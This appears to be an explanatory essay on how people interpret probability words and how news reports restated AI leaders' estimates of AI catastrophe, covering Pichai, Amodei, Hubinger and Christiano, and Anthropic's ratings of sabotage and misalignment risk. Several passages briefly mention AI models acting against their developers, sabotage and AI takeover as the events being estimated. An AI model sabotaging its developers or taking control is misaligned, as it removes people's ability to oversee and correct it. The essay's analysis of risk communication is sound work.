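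Those participants were following instructions. In the 2015 study, Sirota and Juanchich instead gave 132 Americans the same two 50% risks to communicate, then asked what they had been trying to do. About 42% of the stated aims were to be tactful or to avoid blame for a wrong prediction. When the risk concerned a friend's investment, 6% of answers from people who aimed to inform used a phrase weaker than "evenly probable", compared with 26% from those who aimed to be tactful and 47% from those who aimed to avoid blame.

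The researchers also asked each participant what number they attached to their chosen phrase. Across both scenarios, the phrases of people who aimed to inform averaged about 57%, compared with roughly 50% for tactful speakers and 46% for blame-avoiders. The true figure was 50%, so on average the tactful speakers conveyed the risk almost exactly, while the informative speakers overstated it.

This suggests that listeners who correct for politeness can easily overdo it. In the French study, people who suspected tact gave numbers 14 to 19 points higher than people who did not. That difference is about twice the reduction that tact produced among American speakers, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different phrases and situations. Sirota and Juanchich also point out that listeners in earlier research thought speakers were mainly protecting themselves, while most speakers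 in their own study said they were trying to inform.

An AI executive speaking to the public has different reasons to soften or exaggerate a risk than someone discussing a friend's car. Sounding alarmed may hurt a company that sells AI, which could lead its chief executive to soften a statement. An executive who wants regulation, or who fears blame for failing to foresee a disaster, has a reason to exaggerate. Four answers in the 2015 study described this kind of exaggeration, with participants overstating the risk because it was "better safe than sorry". Anyone who assumes that all leaders understate the danger will therefore adjust some statements in the wrong direction.

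In four experiments reported in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2012), listeners suspected that even numerical probabilities might be attempts to soften bad news, and they adjusted the risk upward if they thought the speaker was being polite or cautious. Some people who hear Dario Amodei's 25% may likewise assume that he privately believes something higher.

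### Phrases that emphasize the event or its absence

"There is a small chance of rain" and "rain is unlikely" can describe the same probability, but the first draws attention to it raining and the second to it not raining. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen calls this property of a phrase its directionality. Phrases like "a chance" are positive, and phrases like "unlikely" or "uncertain" are negative. To find out which kind a phrase is, researchers add "because" and ask people to finish the sentence. People complete "it is possible that she will win, because" with her strengths, and "it is uncertain that she will win, because" with her opponent's.

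In the award lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) recalled an early demonstration with two imaginary forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. A second group was told that the price did reach $20, and two-thirds of them thought the first forecaster had been more right. The first forecaster got more credit, despite seeming to give the lower probability, because "possible" emphasized what then happened.

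Directionality can also change decisions. Teigen and Wibecke Brun described a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone advised trying it when there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when this was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean a 30% to 35% chance. Among people who saw only a number, 58% recommended it.

Much larger and newer experiments confirm the basic effect. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. In the first, 301 British residents assigned numbers to low-probability phrases and chose between a reason for a flood ("it is close to the river") and a reason against one.

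| Phrase | Average probability | Chose the reason against a flood |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 19% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% |

The phrases that made people think the flood would not happen had slightly higher average probabilities. A list of numbers for each phrase would not show this. In a later experiment, participants thought that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree with a forecast that called 3°C of warming "unlikely", but that 59 would agree if it gave the same warming "a small probability". Negative wording did not reduce concern about the climate in that experiment but did in the next one, so its effect on attention is better established than its effect on concern.

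In AI, then, a leader who calls extinction "unlikely" may seem to disagree with more worried colleagues, while one who says there is "a small chance" may seem to agree with them, even if both leaders would say 15%. The evidence for this effect on perceived agreement comes from climate forecasts, which have a large scientific literature behind them, so the effect may differ for AI. The evidence for directionality itself is stronger. Researchers have found it in English, Norwegian, French, Chinese and Japanese, and listeners mostly agree on whether a phrase is positive or negative even when they disagree about what probability it means.

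These experiments did not include "non-zero", but the sentence-completion test can be applied to it. People would most naturally complete "There is a non-zero risk that AI will wipe out humanity, because" with a way it could happen. "Non-zero" is therefore probably a positive phrase, since the negation applies to the risk being zero. A scientist who puts the risk at 0.1% could truthfully call it "non-zero" or "extremely unlikely". The first wording prompts listeners to imagine the catastrophe, and the second prompts them to think of reasons it won't happen. So "non-zero" can sound like a warning even when the speaker means only that they cannot rule the risk out.

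In Hassabis's phrase "definitely non-zero", "definitely" expresses only his certainty that the probability is above zero. It doesn't raise the probability, as "very" does in "very likely". A listener who treats the two words alike will hear a larger risk than he described.

The wording may also depend on what the speaker is responding to. Teigen's 2022 review describes research in which people called a 60% probability "probable" if it had risen from 30%, but "not certain" if it had fallen from 90%. A leader whose estimate hasn't changed might likewise say "non-zero" to someone who dismisses the danger and "far from certain" to someone who thinks doom is inevitable. Anyone converting such statements into probabilities should therefore read the interviewer's question as well as the answer.

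### When harm comes in degrees

AI could cause anything from a small financial loss to the death of everyone, and people use some probability words in unexpected ways when outcomes vary in size. Teigen told students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked to complete "it is possible to win", 80% wrote $1,000. They also completed "it is almost impossible to win" with $1,000. Both sentences describe a chance of 1 in 1,000, which is far below any usual translation of "possible".

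People use "can" in a similar way. Teigen and colleagues showed participants how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and asked how long such a battery "can" last. Participants tended to choose extreme values. A scientist who says that AI "could kill everyone" may likewise be naming the worst outcome they consider possible, without implying a probability anywhere near the 40% that quiz participants give "could happen".

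People use "likely", by contrast, for typical outcomes, even when those outcomes are improbable. When people were shown a range of possible costs for a highway, 79% called a narrow band in the middle likely, although it had only a 16% chance of containing the final cost. Few said the same of equally probable costs at either end. If a leader says "serious harm from AI is likely", listeners may picture moderate harm, and it would be a mistake to apply the 75% usually assigned to "likely" to extinction.

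### "More than 10%" and "less than 20%"

A person who believes the chance of catastrophe is 15% can truthfully say "more than 10%" or "less than 20%", but the two statements leave different impressions. Teigen compares them to descriptions of an audience, where "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd and "less than 200" suggests that some were missing.

*More than 50 percent or less than 70 percent chance* (Hohle and Teigen, 2017) reports three experiments with climate-related forecasts that gave only a minimum or maximum probability, such as a "more than 70%" or "less than 90%" chance of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific. Minimums drew attention to the event happening, and maximums drew attention to it not happening. A minimum can also suggest that the probability is rising. If the event occurs, some listeners may consider "at least 50%" a better forecast than an exact 60%, although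 it is less precise.

Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" for extinction within a decade should therefore sound more alarming than "under 20%" would, even if the speaker believed 15% in both cases. A listener may also conclude that Hubinger's estimate has been rising or that his real figure is well above 10%, though his words support neither conclusion.

The speaker's figure may not be far above the minimum, because a person who believed 60% and wanted to be informative would probably say "more than half". But 10% is a round number that is alarming enough to make the point, so a speaker might stop there without deciding what they believe. Ulmer and colleagues note that people often use round numbers when they do not know the exact value.

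There is less evidence on bounds than on directionality in words, and weather and climate forecasts are updated more regularly than remarks about extinction. Forecasters regularly update their estimates for La Niña, so a listener may reasonably wonder whether "more than 70%" means the chance has gone up. Most AI leaders give a figure only occasionally, so to tell whether it has risen, a listener has to find an earlier figure for the same event and the same period.

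## Fixed scales of probability words, and adding numbers to them

Organizations that regularly publish forecasts have tried to remove this ambiguity by choosing a short list of phrases, assigning each one a range of probabilities, and telling their writers to use only those phrases. If AI leaders did the same, nobody would have to guess what "pretty high" meant. But this works only if readers adopt the official meanings and the scale has enough phrases for small probabilities.

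### Three official scales

The table compares scales from climate science, American intelligence and British intelligence. The climate scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The British scale comes from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

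| IPCC | United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom (probability yardstick) |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% |
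| Likely: 66–100% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% |

The scales put similar phrases in a similar order but assign them different numbers. An event with a 40% chance is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" on the American one and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. "Very unlikely" covers 0% to 10% on the IPCC's scale and 5% to 20% on the American one, so the ranges overlap only from 5% to 10%. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compared the American scale with an older British one and found that they differed on every phrase.

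The scales also have different gaps and overlaps. The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a 95% probability is "likely" as well as "very likely". The British scale has no phrase for exactly 50%. The American scale stops at 1% and 99%, so it has no phrase for a one-in-a-thousand event.

British officials prefer words because they think a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence allows. Demis Hassabis declined to give a p(doom) for much the same reason. But the officials want analysts to commit themselves, and they discourage statements that something "might" happen. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* adds that analysts who use any other probability wording should explain what it means.

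All three organizations separate the likelihood of an event from the quality of the evidence, which they call confidence. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean they don't know. AI leaders often mix the two. When Lila Ibrahim said that anything beyond "not zero" would be a guess, she was mostly describing the quality of her evidence, and none of the three likelihood scales has a phrase for evidence quality.

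### How readers interpret the official phrases

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimate the probabilities its authors had in mind. One group saw only the verbal phrases, and a second could also open the IPCC's table defining them at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each phrase in the sentences.

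Participants read the phrases as closer to the middle of the scale than their official definitions. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the official minimum of 90%, and a quarter of participants put it under 70%. "Very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%, had a median of 33%. Access to the table helped only slightly. When the sentences included numbers, the medians moved to 90% and 17%, and the share of best estimates outside the official ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

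The result for "very unlikely" probably exaggerates the problem. To get enough negative phrases, the researchers had rewritten some sentences, and one of the three "very unlikely" sentences became a double negative about heat waves not becoming more frequent. A participant who read the other two as 10% but misread this one as 80% would average 33%. The result for "very likely" doesn't have this weakness.

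Budescu's team later repeated the experiment in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample took the phrases to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Wintle and colleagues, participants' interpretations matched the official scale 27% of the time when they had a link to the table and 40% when the numbers were in the sentence. Participants clicked the link only one time in eight.

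Adding numbers also made readers of different languages interpret the words more similarly. This is useful for an international body, because *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers depart from the IPCC's meanings much more than British readers do.

Even with the numbers in front of them, most people's interpretations didn't match the IPCC's scale. Its overlapping ranges may be part of the reason, since interpretations matched the American scale, whose ranges don't overlap, much better when Wintle and colleagues tested it. They measured how far each participant's range for a phrase overlapped the official one by dividing the part the two ranges shared by the whole span they covered. For example, if a reader thinks "very unlikely" means 1% to 15% and the official range is 5% to 20%, the two share 10 points out of a span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

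| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words with a pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Words with the range in the sentence | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link opened the table. If an AI company defined its terms in an appendix, many readers would probably miss the definitions.

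Ho and colleagues tried changing the scale to suit its readers. They averaged people's membership functions for each phrase, then put the boundary between neighboring phrases where both fitted equally well. For the climate phrases, they built the scale from Americans' answers and tested it on British and Australian participants. Between 45% and 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's. A scale built from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts' answers matched 79% of British analysts' judgments, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British one, though only 27 British analysts took part.

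The new climate scale is easier to understand partly because its end categories are wider. "Very unlikely" runs from 0% to 15%, so a reader cannot tell whether it means a 1% risk or a 14% one. For AI catastrophe, this would remove detail in the range where people most need it.

Official scales also help only if writers follow them. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of American intelligence assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" and "unlikely" without following it, so a reader who looked up those words in ICD 203 might find a range the analyst didn't intend.

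### Whether to keep the words

When a forecast gives a numerical range, the probability word beside it may be unnecessary. In one experiment, about 1,200 Canadians and Americans saw NATO's scale and then read an intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. People who read only a range, such as "60%–90%", matched NATO's intended meaning as well as people who read "likely" with the same range. Among those who read only the word, the median answer was close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely".

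The forecast may have confused some of them, because it concerned half of the civilians surviving or dying and did not specify whether that meant exactly half or at least half. But the people who saw numbers faced the same ambiguity and did much better.

When a writer gives both a word and a number, the order matters. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which Jenkins and colleagues compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people tended to pick outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it, as though "unlikely" meant "never happens". When the number came first, their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. A leader who wants to convey a 20% risk should therefore put the number first.

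*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words communicate an implied recommendation more clearly than they communicate a probability, and that the reverse is true of numbers. This can make words attractive to someone who wants to persuade. In two experiments reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024), people used language strategically when communicating numerical estimates to persuade others. An executive who prefers a phrase to a percentage may be avoiding false precision or want the freedom that a phrase allows.

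Numbers are safer than words for anyone who has to pass the estimate on. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) used messages from official documents on politics, the environment, health and the economy, and found that numbers were more likely than words to transmit a message accurately.

### Small probabilities

The official scales fit AI risk poorly because many estimates lie near the bottom. Published figures for AI catastrophe include about 0.4%, the median from one panel of experienced forecasters, and Dario Amodei's 25%. These figures refer to different events. The table lists hypothetical estimates in this range from several people for the same event, each with the official phrase whose range is the narrowest that includes it.

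| Estimate | IPCC | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Exceptionally unlikely | No phrase | Remote chance |
| 4% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 25% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The scales preserve some of the disagreement, but they can hide large differences. On the British scale, 0.4% and 4% are both a "remote chance". If the event is the death of all 8 billion people, the expected deaths are 32 million at 0.4% and 320 million at 4%. A precaution that is too expensive at the lower probability might be well worth its cost at the higher one. The IPCC's scale can hide even more, because its ranges overlap and an author could accurately call all four estimates "unlikely".

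Amodei's 25% would be "unlikely" on all three scales. The label is correct, but it would draw attention to the catastrophe not happening, and few listeners would guess from it that the speaker saw a one-in-four chance of things going badly. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving a numerical range instead of a phrase when there is enough information. They also suggest reporting the chance of dying together with the chance of surviving, to reduce framing effects. Amodei did something similar when he paired his 25% with a 75% chance that things go well.

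One solution would be to add more phrases at the bottom of the scale. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for ranges such as 0% to 5%, or even 0% to 1%, but they doubt readers could tell many more than seven categories apart. When asked for probability words, people produce only five or six, although forecasters can distinguish nine to twelve numerical categories.

Fixed scales have had discouraging results in medicine. European drug guidelines use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. In the studies pooled in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people took "rare" to mean about 10%, which is at least a hundred times too high. People would probably also read too high a number into a new phrase for a 0.4% risk of AI catastrophe.

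Odds avoid this problem because they can express a probability of any size. British emergency planners already use them. According to a planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to enter the national security risk assessment. That is 5,000 times smaller than the 5% below which the government's intelligence analysts don't distinguish between risks.

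Another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) gives a threshold of 1 in 20,000 over five years for natural hazards and accidents. This looks five times higher, but the yearly risk is about the same, so odds can only be compared if their time periods are stated.

Forecasts also need a clearly defined event. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about a forecast of a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents, even if they agree about the probability, because they define "large" or "abrupt" differently. "Doom" is similarly vague. An AI leader could instead say, "I think the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050 is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20." Even this wide range is more informative than "remote chance".

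### "Low" risk in Anthropic's reports

AI companies' risk reports also contain official probability words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's deployed models acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

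METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. This explanation replaces one vague phrase with another, since readers still have to decide how large a risk must be to count as significant.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating covered the situation up to July 15. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so the boundary between the two ratings is unclear.

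The name of the risk also changed. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the company's first threat model "Sabotage", while *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* gives the August name as "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". The event definition may not have changed with the name, but anyone comparing the ratings should check whether both cover the same outcomes.

None of the three official scales uses "low" as a term for likelihood, though the IPCC and British intelligence use it for confidence. British residents in the flood experiment took "the likelihood is low" to mean about 18%, and Anthropic presumably meant something much smaller. Unless a company attaches a range to the word, readers can reasonably take it to mean anything from a tiny fraction of 1% to several percent. They also can't tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or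 grew tenfold.

Two people can agree that a risk is low even if one means 0.1% and the other means 3%. Kent's colleagues likewise all signed an estimate containing "serious possibility", though they meant different probabilities by it.

The word also leaves out the reason for the rating. A risk that is low only because models cannot yet do enough damage may rise with the next, more capable model, whereas a low rating based on effective safeguards may hold for longer.

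A single rating also doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. In February Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research and development, meaning AI taking over research work, was "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Someone could accept that criticism and still believe that the risk was very low. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating stayed at "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction than before. This doesn't match the "very low" reported for February, so either the two accounts describe different parts of Anthropic's assessment, or one of them doesn't use Anthropic's wording.

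A "low" rating also covers much less than a p(doom). Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, was one of two internal reviewers of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report. His figure is consistent with the report's "very low", because the report concerned models in use in the summer of 2025, while Hubinger was speaking about a decade in which AI could become far more capable. Someone compiling p(doom)s should not record a company's rating of its current models as its leaders' probability of catastrophe.

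## How news reports and forecasters restate leaders' remarks

Most people learn what a leader said from a headline or summary, often one based on another outlet's summary. In four well-known cases, the number usually stayed the same while the event, deadline, condition or speaker changed, so a reader who checks only the number would miss most of these changes.

### Sundar Pichai and Lex Fridman's 10%

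On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, Fridman described p(doom) to Sundar Pichai as the probability that advanced AI might destroy human civilization. He put his own at "about 10%" and asked for Pichai's. According to the transcript, Pichai gave no number. He argued that a company can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works toward one goal, and that humanity is much harder to unite but would unite if p(doom) were high. He called the underlying risk "pretty high" and expressed faith in humanity's response.

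Someone who built a tool for searching podcast interviews about AI safety later listed Pichai as estimating about 10%. That figure was Fridman's, and Pichai neither accepted nor disputed it. His own phrase, "pretty high", could mean more or less than 10%. The mistake is easy to make because a search for "p(doom)" leads to a passage containing a percentage, with Pichai's name just below it.

In the transcript, the confusing words "but that doesn't mean" appear only in the clip that opens the episode, just before "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the interview itself, Pichai calls the risk high without those words. A person typed the transcript, and the podcast warns that it may contain errors.

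Axios' *Amodei on AI* quotes Pichai as optimistic about p(doom), "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high." Only the clip's version has a "but" at that point, so the three dots probably replace "that doesn't mean I think", and leaving out those words reverses the literal meaning. Axios was probably right about what Pichai meant, but its readers couldn't know that the quotation depended on a judgment about a garbled sentence. Axios also left out his faith in humanity, which was his reason for being optimistic.

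In *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, Okemwa used the same shortened quotation and credited it to Axios, but restored the missing half by adding that Pichai was counting on humanity to rally. Okemwa also changed the "underlying risk" to the probability of existential doom and called the catastrophe "imminent", although Pichai had given no date. The first change matters more because Pichai had said he was optimistic about p(doom), so a headline that calls the probability of doom "pretty high" comes close to reversing his view.

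None of these versions includes what came next. Fridman said that people should also consider the probability of doom without AI, since AI might protect civilization from other threats, and Pichai agreed. This could change what a high risk from AI implies. Suppose other threats carry a 15% chance of catastrophe, and AI would cut that to 5% while adding an independent 8% risk of its own. The total with AI would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or about 12.6%, which is lower than the risk without it. (Pichai gave no such figures.)

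### Dario Amodei's 25%

On September 17, 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Dario Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei replied that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios defined p(doom) for its readers as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity".

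That explanation applies to VandeHei's question, but it's unclear whether it also applies to Amodei's answer, because he objected to the term and then chose different words. He may have accepted the question's meaning and disliked only the jargon, or he may have wanted to answer a broader question. A post on X with a video of the exchange also described the event more broadly, saying the question was about AI ending "in disaster".

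Three later accounts repeated the 25% figure but differed on what it referred to: TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Version | Event given a 25% chance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's own words | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
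| TechRadar, article | A "society-ending disaster" | None |
| Windows Central, headline | Job losses and security risks | None |
| Windows Central, end of article | AI "dooming us all" | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human extinction | "The next few decades" |

TechRadar quoted Amodei exactly in its headline, then told readers that he meant threats to societal systems, existential risks and badly misused AI, among other things. This is a reasonable guess, but the quotations in the article don't confirm it.

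Job losses are the least plausible reading of the 25% figure. Amodei had predicted that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years, and he said in the same interview that the government would probably have to provide for some of the people affected. He would presumably put the chance of job losses well above 25%. Windows Central also listed job losses, national security risks and a 25% chance of disaster as separate warnings just below the headline, so the headline seems to have combined them.

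The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting project that Philip Tetlock is part of, changed Amodei's remark the most. It wrote that he had estimated "a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades", and linked to the Axios article. That article mentions the destruction of humanity only when explaining the question, and it gives no deadline.

The institute then compared this with experts' estimates of a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe, which it defines as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so anyone who gave extinction a 25% chance by 2050 would have to give catastrophe at least 25%, more than twelve times the experts' figure. But if "really, really badly" includes outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, Amodei could put 2% on mass death, as the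 experts do, and 23% on other bad outcomes.

The institute used this comparison to support its statement that forecasts of catastrophic AI risk "vary wildly". That may well be true. Estimates from the four AI models in its own project ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for a catastrophe by 2050, and these do show disagreement because they all concern the same event and date.

Amodei's earlier estimate may also have changed in the retelling. Axios wrote that he had given a p(doom) of 25% in the past. *Experts are highly concerned* quotes an earlier remark in which he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at "somewhere between 10 to 25%". If Axios was referring to this remark, it reported the top of his range as his estimate. A reader would then think his view had not changed, when it may have risen from somewhere in that range to 25%.

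### Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Evan Hubinger's figure comes from a post on X on September 9, 2026, which TechSpot reproduced. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill all humans, then gave his personal estimate as ">10% within the next decade".

Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which was about four years away. The other post said "within the next decade", which most naturally means by September 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both posts accurately, but its opening summary said the researchers warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which is Coxon's deadline.

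Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post word for word, then described his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, and the 2030 deadline removes about six of them, which makes the forecast more alarming. Shendruk also called the estimate a "one in ten chance", which turns a minimum into an exact figure. These changes do not affect Shendruk's argument that such numbers are hunches with no data behind them. But a forecaster who took Hubinger's estimate from the article would record the wrong deadline, and could easily record the wrong number too.

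Scribner weakened the estimate, writing that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. But Scribner was describing researchers as a group, and Hubinger had said "we" only about the belief that AI could kill everyone, while giving the number as his own. "Non-zero" may be a fair account of what the group had said publicly, but it omits the figure that caused much of the alarm.

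PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* did better, keeping the minimum probability, the event and the ten-year period in the headline. PinkNews put its whole paraphrase in quotation marks, as though Hubinger had written that sentence, while Tom's Hardware quoted only the words he used.

Even these headlines are slightly inaccurate, because a 10% chance that AI "could" kill everyone is literally the chance that AI becomes able to, which is higher than the chance that it does. Hubinger's own wording is loose, but he most likely meant the chance that AI will kill everyone. Fortune (2026) avoided the problem by quoting both of his sentences in full.

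Short versions also tend to leave out which AI systems the danger comes from. According to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, Hubinger said that existing models presented a "low" risk and that he was concerned about future systems able to improve themselves. Without that detail, a reader could think the 10% applies to the chatbot they already use. TechSpot changed another part of the post, reporting that Anthropic has no plan for what to do if AI kills everyone. Hubinger had written that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning a plan to prevent the disaster.

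### Paul Christiano's several probabilities

*OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) quotes two probabilities that Paul Christiano gave in an April 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast. One was a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The other was "a 50-50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. The second figure is higher partly because "doom" can include futures in which most people survive, and because it is conditional on human-level AI arriving.

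The interview produced at least three different headline numbers. Bove's headline used the 10% to 20% range, Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used only the top of that range, and TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the 50%. Someone who saw all three could easily think Christiano kept changing his mind.

News reports repeated the 50% figure. In 2024, when Christiano was appointed head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, Ars Technica described him as known for predicting a 50 percent chance that AI development could end in "doom". The passage, reproduced in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, does not mention human-level AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further, describing a "50/50" chance of AI "wiping out humanity", though it included a social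 media post that kept the condition "once AI systems are human-level intelligent".

Dropping the condition matters little if Christiano was nearly sure that human-level AI would arrive, but changing "doom" to the end of humanity matters much more, as his own figures show. He published a fuller set of estimates after seeing people misinterpret the numbers he had given on a podcast. Some of those estimates appear here, with "powerful AI" meaning AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete.

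| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during or soon after the arrival of powerful AI | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for other deaths and 15% for other failures such as a permanent dystopia. It is probably close to what Christiano meant by a 50-50 chance of doom. The event The Daily Beast described is closest to the second row, whose probability is 11%, less than a quarter of the number in the article. Christiano also warned that these were rough guesses and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next, so the difference between 46% and 50% isn't meaningful.

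Reporters had similar trouble with Christiano's remarks in November 2026, when he was on OpenAI's board. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that developing AI "along the most rapid trajectory" would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, introduced this as a coin toss that "may be the best odds we get" over the next year or so. This version dropped the condition, added a deadline, and turned an estimate for an especially dangerous path into the best case.

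Wilkins then quoted Christiano's overall figure, which contradicts that introduction. Christiano gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that, within a year, AI misalignment would stop people from living normally because they were dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. That leaves about an 80% chance of avoiding these outcomes for a year, far better than a coin toss.

In the same lectures, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as AI systems being in control while people are unable to stop them, and thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" in one. Wells (2026) quoted these remarks carefully in *Driverless*, but in the subtitle Christiano's claim became that AI will probably kill most of us.

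The subtitle may draw on another of his remarks. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him telling the audience that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die" is an AI accident. But the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. Suppose someone's chance of dying from an AI accident is 30%, from heart disease 25%, from cancer 25% and from anything else 20%. AI is the most likely cause, but there is a 70% chance that something else kills them. Gibbs' headline also replaced "most people in this room" with "you", which would be wrong for many elderly readers.

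On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast later that month, Christiano said the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is a fair shortening but more exact than the remark. An estimate of 4%, for example, is closer to 1% by subtraction but closer to 10% by ratio, so Christiano's words do not clearly rule it out.

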